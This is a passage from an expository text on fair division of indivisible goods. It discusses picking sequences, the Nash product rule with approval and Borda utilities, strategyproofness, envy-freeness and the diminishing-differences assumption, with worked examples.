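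q + q/m = q × (m + 1)/m

So each pick adds m points to the picker's expected utility from the later picks and multiplies the other person's by (m + 1)/m. Working backwards from the last pick gives the expected utilities for any sequence. With four items, they are:

| Picking sequence | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben | 6.67 | 5.63 | 12.29 |
| Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann | 6.00 | 6.25 | 12.25 |
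| Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben | 7.00 | 5.00 | 12.00 |

Kalinowski and colleagues prove that alternation is best in general. They describe every other sequence by where it departs from alternation, then show by induction that the departures never raise the total. Alternation also does nearly as well as an organizer who knew both rankings and gave each item to whoever ranked it higher. With four items, such an organizer would average 12.5 points, while a random division would average 10.

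The theorem concerns the expected total, which is not a measure of fairness. Reversing the order in the second round lowers the expected total by only 0.04 points and makes the two shares more equal. For particular rankings, other sequences can produce a higher total than alternation. In an example with six items, alternation produces 23 points, while a sequence in which the second person picks only once produces 25, of which that person gets 5.

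The result holds for any scale with equal steps, but not for approval utilities. Suppose there are three items and each person approves their top two. If Ann picks first and last, she gets her favourite and has an even chance of also getting her second choice. Ben always gets an item he approves, so the expected total utility is 2.5. If Ann picks twice before Ben, she gets both items she approves, and Ben approves the last one with probability 2/3, for an expected total of 2.67.

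Picking sequences have another advantage that doesn't depend on any scale. Walsh (2020) notes in *Fair Division* that if people pick honestly and in the same order every round, the result is envy-free up to one item. Ann never envies anyone who picks after her, because she chooses before them in every round. If Ben picks before her, she doesn't envy him once his first item is set aside. Each of her picks then comes before his next one, so she likes each of her items at least as much as the corresponding item of his. This argument uses only her ranking and the assumption that utilities are additive. But the result may not be Pareto optimal. Two people might both gain by trading one item for several, which would leave them with bundles of different sizes.

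Picking honestly is not always best. Suppose Ann ranks a over b over c, Ben ranks b over c over a, and Ann picks first and last. If she takes a first, Ben takes b and she gets a and c, worth 4 points. If she takes b first, Ben takes c, leaving her a, for a total of 5 points. With two people, a computer can quickly find the best play for both. With an unlimited number of people and Borda utilities, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

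In *A Parallel Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Huang, Lou and Wen, 2014), everyone names their favourite remaining item at the same time, and people who name the same item draw lots for it. With three people and eight items, the expected total is 50.4 points, compared with 49.9 when people take turns picking in the best order.

### The Nash product with approval utilities

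For any additive utilities, an allocation with the highest Nash product is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one item. Finding one can be very hard, but with approval utilities it is easy. Every item that someone approves should go to a person who approves it, so the total utility is fixed and only its distribution matters. Moving an item from someone with a approved items to someone with b, who also approves it, changes the product of their utilities from ab to

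(a − 1)(b + 1) = ab + a − b − 1

which is an improvement if a is greater than b + 1.

Passing items through a third person can raise the product of utilities even when the person with fewer items approves nothing held by the person with more. Suppose Ann has a, b and c, Ben has d and e, and Cara has f. All three approve their own items, Ben also approves c, and Cara also approves e. The product of their utilities is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Cara approves none of Ann's items, but if Ann gives c to Ben and Ben gives e to Cara, the product rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020) use the fact that a Pareto optimal allocation has the highest product exactly when no such chain leads from one person to another with at least two fewer items.

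*Maximizing Nash product social welfare in allocating indivisible goods* (Darmann and Schauer, 2015) turns the problem into a network flow problem, which computers can solve quickly. Each item flows through a person who approves it. With n people, a person's first item has weight n, their second n², their third n³ and so on, so the flow with the lowest total weight spreads the items as evenly as the approvals allow.

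With approval utilities, there is also no need to choose between maximizing the product of utilities and helping the worst-off person, because the allocations with the highest product are exactly those that maximize the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on.

Halpern and colleagues show that the Nash rule is strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking. Among the allocations with the highest product of utilities, the rule chooses the best one for the first person on a fixed list, breaking any remaining ties in favour of the second person, and so on. It leaves items that nobody approves unallocated. Even a group then cannot misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Falsely approving an item doesn't help, because the rule counts that item towards the person's share. Someone who hides an approved item can at best get another item in its place.

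Halpern and colleagues prove that no version of the Nash rule is strategyproof if it has to allocate every item, including those nobody approves. Suppose Ann likes items a and b, Ben likes only b, and Ann is first on the list. If both are honest, Ann gets a and Ben gets b. If Ann says she likes only b, she gets b instead, and she gains nothing as long as a is left unallocated. But if the rule had to hand out every item and gave her a as well, she would end up with both.

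A lottery can remove the remaining envy before the outcome is known. If two people want the only item, a coin toss gives them equal chances, although the loser will envy the winner afterwards. More generally, Halpern and colleagues construct a lottery over the allocations with the highest product. Nobody prefers another person's chances to their own, and every possible outcome is still envy-free up to one item.

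### Why the Nash rule and not another

Rules other than the Nash rule can also produce fair and efficient results with approval utilities. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives an example with eight items, where Ann approves items 1 to 4 and Ben approves items 3 to 8. The Nash rule gives each of them four items they approve, so the product of their utilities is 16. Giving Ann items 1 and 2 and Ben the other six lowers the product to 12, but this division is also Pareto optimal and envy-free, because Ann approves just two of Ben's items, the same number she receives.

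Brandl and colleagues prove that, with approval utilities, every rule that satisfies the following five axioms maximizes the Nash product:

- The result is envy-free up to one item.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- Renaming the items doesn't change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out every item that someone approves, and no others.
- If a person withdraws approval from an item they did not receive, the allocation stays the same.

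The last two axioms together imply Pareto optimality. Suppose the rule gave Ann an item that she doesn't approve but others do. If all the others withdrew their approval, the last axiom would require Ann to keep the item. But nobody would then approve it, so the fourth axiom would forbid the rule from giving it to anyone. Every item must therefore go to someone who approves it. Brandl and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the five axioms allows other rules.

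These results require that utilities take only two values. Halpern and colleagues point out that with just three possible values, the only Pareto optimal and strategyproof rule is serial dictatorship, in which one person takes everything they want before the next can choose.

### What changes with Borda utilities

Darmann and Schauer prove that finding the highest Nash product is NP-hard with Borda utilities. With approval utilities, passing an item along a chain takes one point from the person at one end and gives one to the person at the other. With Borda utilities, the same item can be worth 4 points to one person and 2 to another, so the total also changes, and we can no longer tell whether an exchange is worthwhile by comparing the sizes of bundles. Baumeister and colleagues show that maximizing the worst-off person's Borda utility is also NP-hard.

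*On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) proves that, for any three non-negative values, no fast algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the highest product of utilities unless P = NP. The same is true of maximizing the worst-off person's utility. With two values, the difficulty of finding the highest product again depends on where the scale starts. A fast algorithm can find it if an approved item is worth 1 and any other item 0, or if the values are 2 and 1, but the problem is NP-hard if they are 4 and 3.

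With approval utilities, adding an item never makes anyone worse off under the Nash rule. Baumeister and colleagues show that this can fail for rankings when the rule favours the worst-off person. In their example, Ann ranks five items a, b, c, d, e, and Ben ranks them d, e, a, c, b. Ann gets a, b and c, worth 12 points, and Ben gets d and e, worth 9. Then a sixth item, f, is added, which Ann ranks just below c and Ben ranks last. The best allocation now gives Ann a, b and f and Ben the rest, for 14 points each. Ann has lost c and received an item she likes less, although there is more to divide. Her score has risen only because the longer list gives more points to the items above f.

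### Fairness judged from the rankings alone

Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, avoid choosing a scale. They call an allocation necessarily envy-free if it is envy-free for every additive utility that fits the rankings. Checking this doesn't require trying every utility. Let uₖ be the value of a person's kth choice, and let Tₖ be the number of items in a bundle that the person ranks in their top k. Then:

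utility of the bundle = (u₁ − u₂)T₁ + (u₂ − u₃)T₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Tₘ₋₁ + uₘTₘ

No weight is negative, so if one bundle contains at least as many of the top k items as another for every k, it is at least as good whatever the values are. If it contains fewer of them for some k, a person who values their top k items almost equally and the rest at almost nothing will prefer the other bundle.

With Borda points, every difference is 1, so this formula extends the earlier one that builds a Borda score from k-approval scores. The scale starts at the value of the last item, which enters the formula as the weight on Tₘ, the size of the bundle.

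For someone who ranks w over x over y over z, the bundle {w, y} is always at least as good as {x, z}. The test cannot decide between {w, z} and {x, y}, because the first bundle contains the top item but the second contains more of the top three.

Necessary envy-freeness is a strong guarantee, but often no allocation provides it. If Ann and Ben both rank w first, whoever doesn't get it may value it above everything else combined. Checking whether a necessarily envy-free allocation exists is easy for two people but NP-complete in general. Proportionality is a weaker requirement: each of n people must value their bundle at no less than 1/n of the value of all the items. Aziz and colleagues give a fast algorithm that checks whether some allocation is proportional for every utility that fits the rankings.

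It is much too lenient to require only that an allocation be fair for some utility that fits the rankings. *Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz, 2017) gives an example in which two people rank eight items the same way. One gets the top three and the last, and the other gets the four in between. This allocation counts as possibly proportional because the second person might value the first seven items almost equally and the last at almost nothing.

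### Assuming that the steps shrink

Segal-Halevi and colleagues propose an assumption between these extremes, called diminishing differences. They assume that the gap in value between a person's first and second choices is at least as large as the gap between their second and third, and so on down the ranking. Borda points satisfy this, as do the values 10, 3, 2 and 1.

Under this assumption, one bundle is certain to be at least as good as another if it contains at least as many items and, for every k up to the size of the other bundle, its k best items have at least as many Borda points in total as the other bundle's k best. The pair w and z meets this condition against x and y, since its best item has 4 points to 3 and both pairs total 5. So nobody with diminishing differences would strictly prefer x and y, even though the two pairs tie on Borda points.

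A bundle with more Borda points overall is not necessarily worth more. With eight items worth 8 down to 1 points, a bundle of the items with 8, 4 and 2 points totals 14, and a bundle of those with 7 and 6 totals 13. But the first bundle's two best items total only 12. If the true values are the squares of the points, which also have diminishing differences, the first bundle is worth 84 and the second 85.

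With this assumption, fair allocations exist more often. Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove that an allocation that is proportional for all utilities with diminishing differences exists exactly when the number of items is a multiple of the number of people and everyone has a different favourite. People can find such an allocation by taking turns picking items, with the order reversing every round. Suppose Ann ranks w over x over y over z, and Ben ranks y over x over w over z. Ann picks w, Ben picks y and x, and Ann gets z. Without the assumption, no allocation is proportional for every utility that fits these rankings, because whoever gets z may consider it worthless and the other three items equally good.

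In simulations with two people and 4 to 16 items, assuming diminishing differences raised the chance of a guaranteed proportional allocation by 20 to 40 percent. The simulated values rarely met this assumption, but the allocation was almost always proportional by those values when there were enough items or the two people's values differed enough.

The guarantee still depends on how people value the items. If Ann values w, x, y and z at 10, 9, 8 and 0, her main concern is to avoid z, and the turn-taking above gives her only 10 of the 27 points. For unpleasant items such as chores, Segal-Halevi and colleagues therefore assume instead that the largest gaps in value are at the bottom of the ranking.
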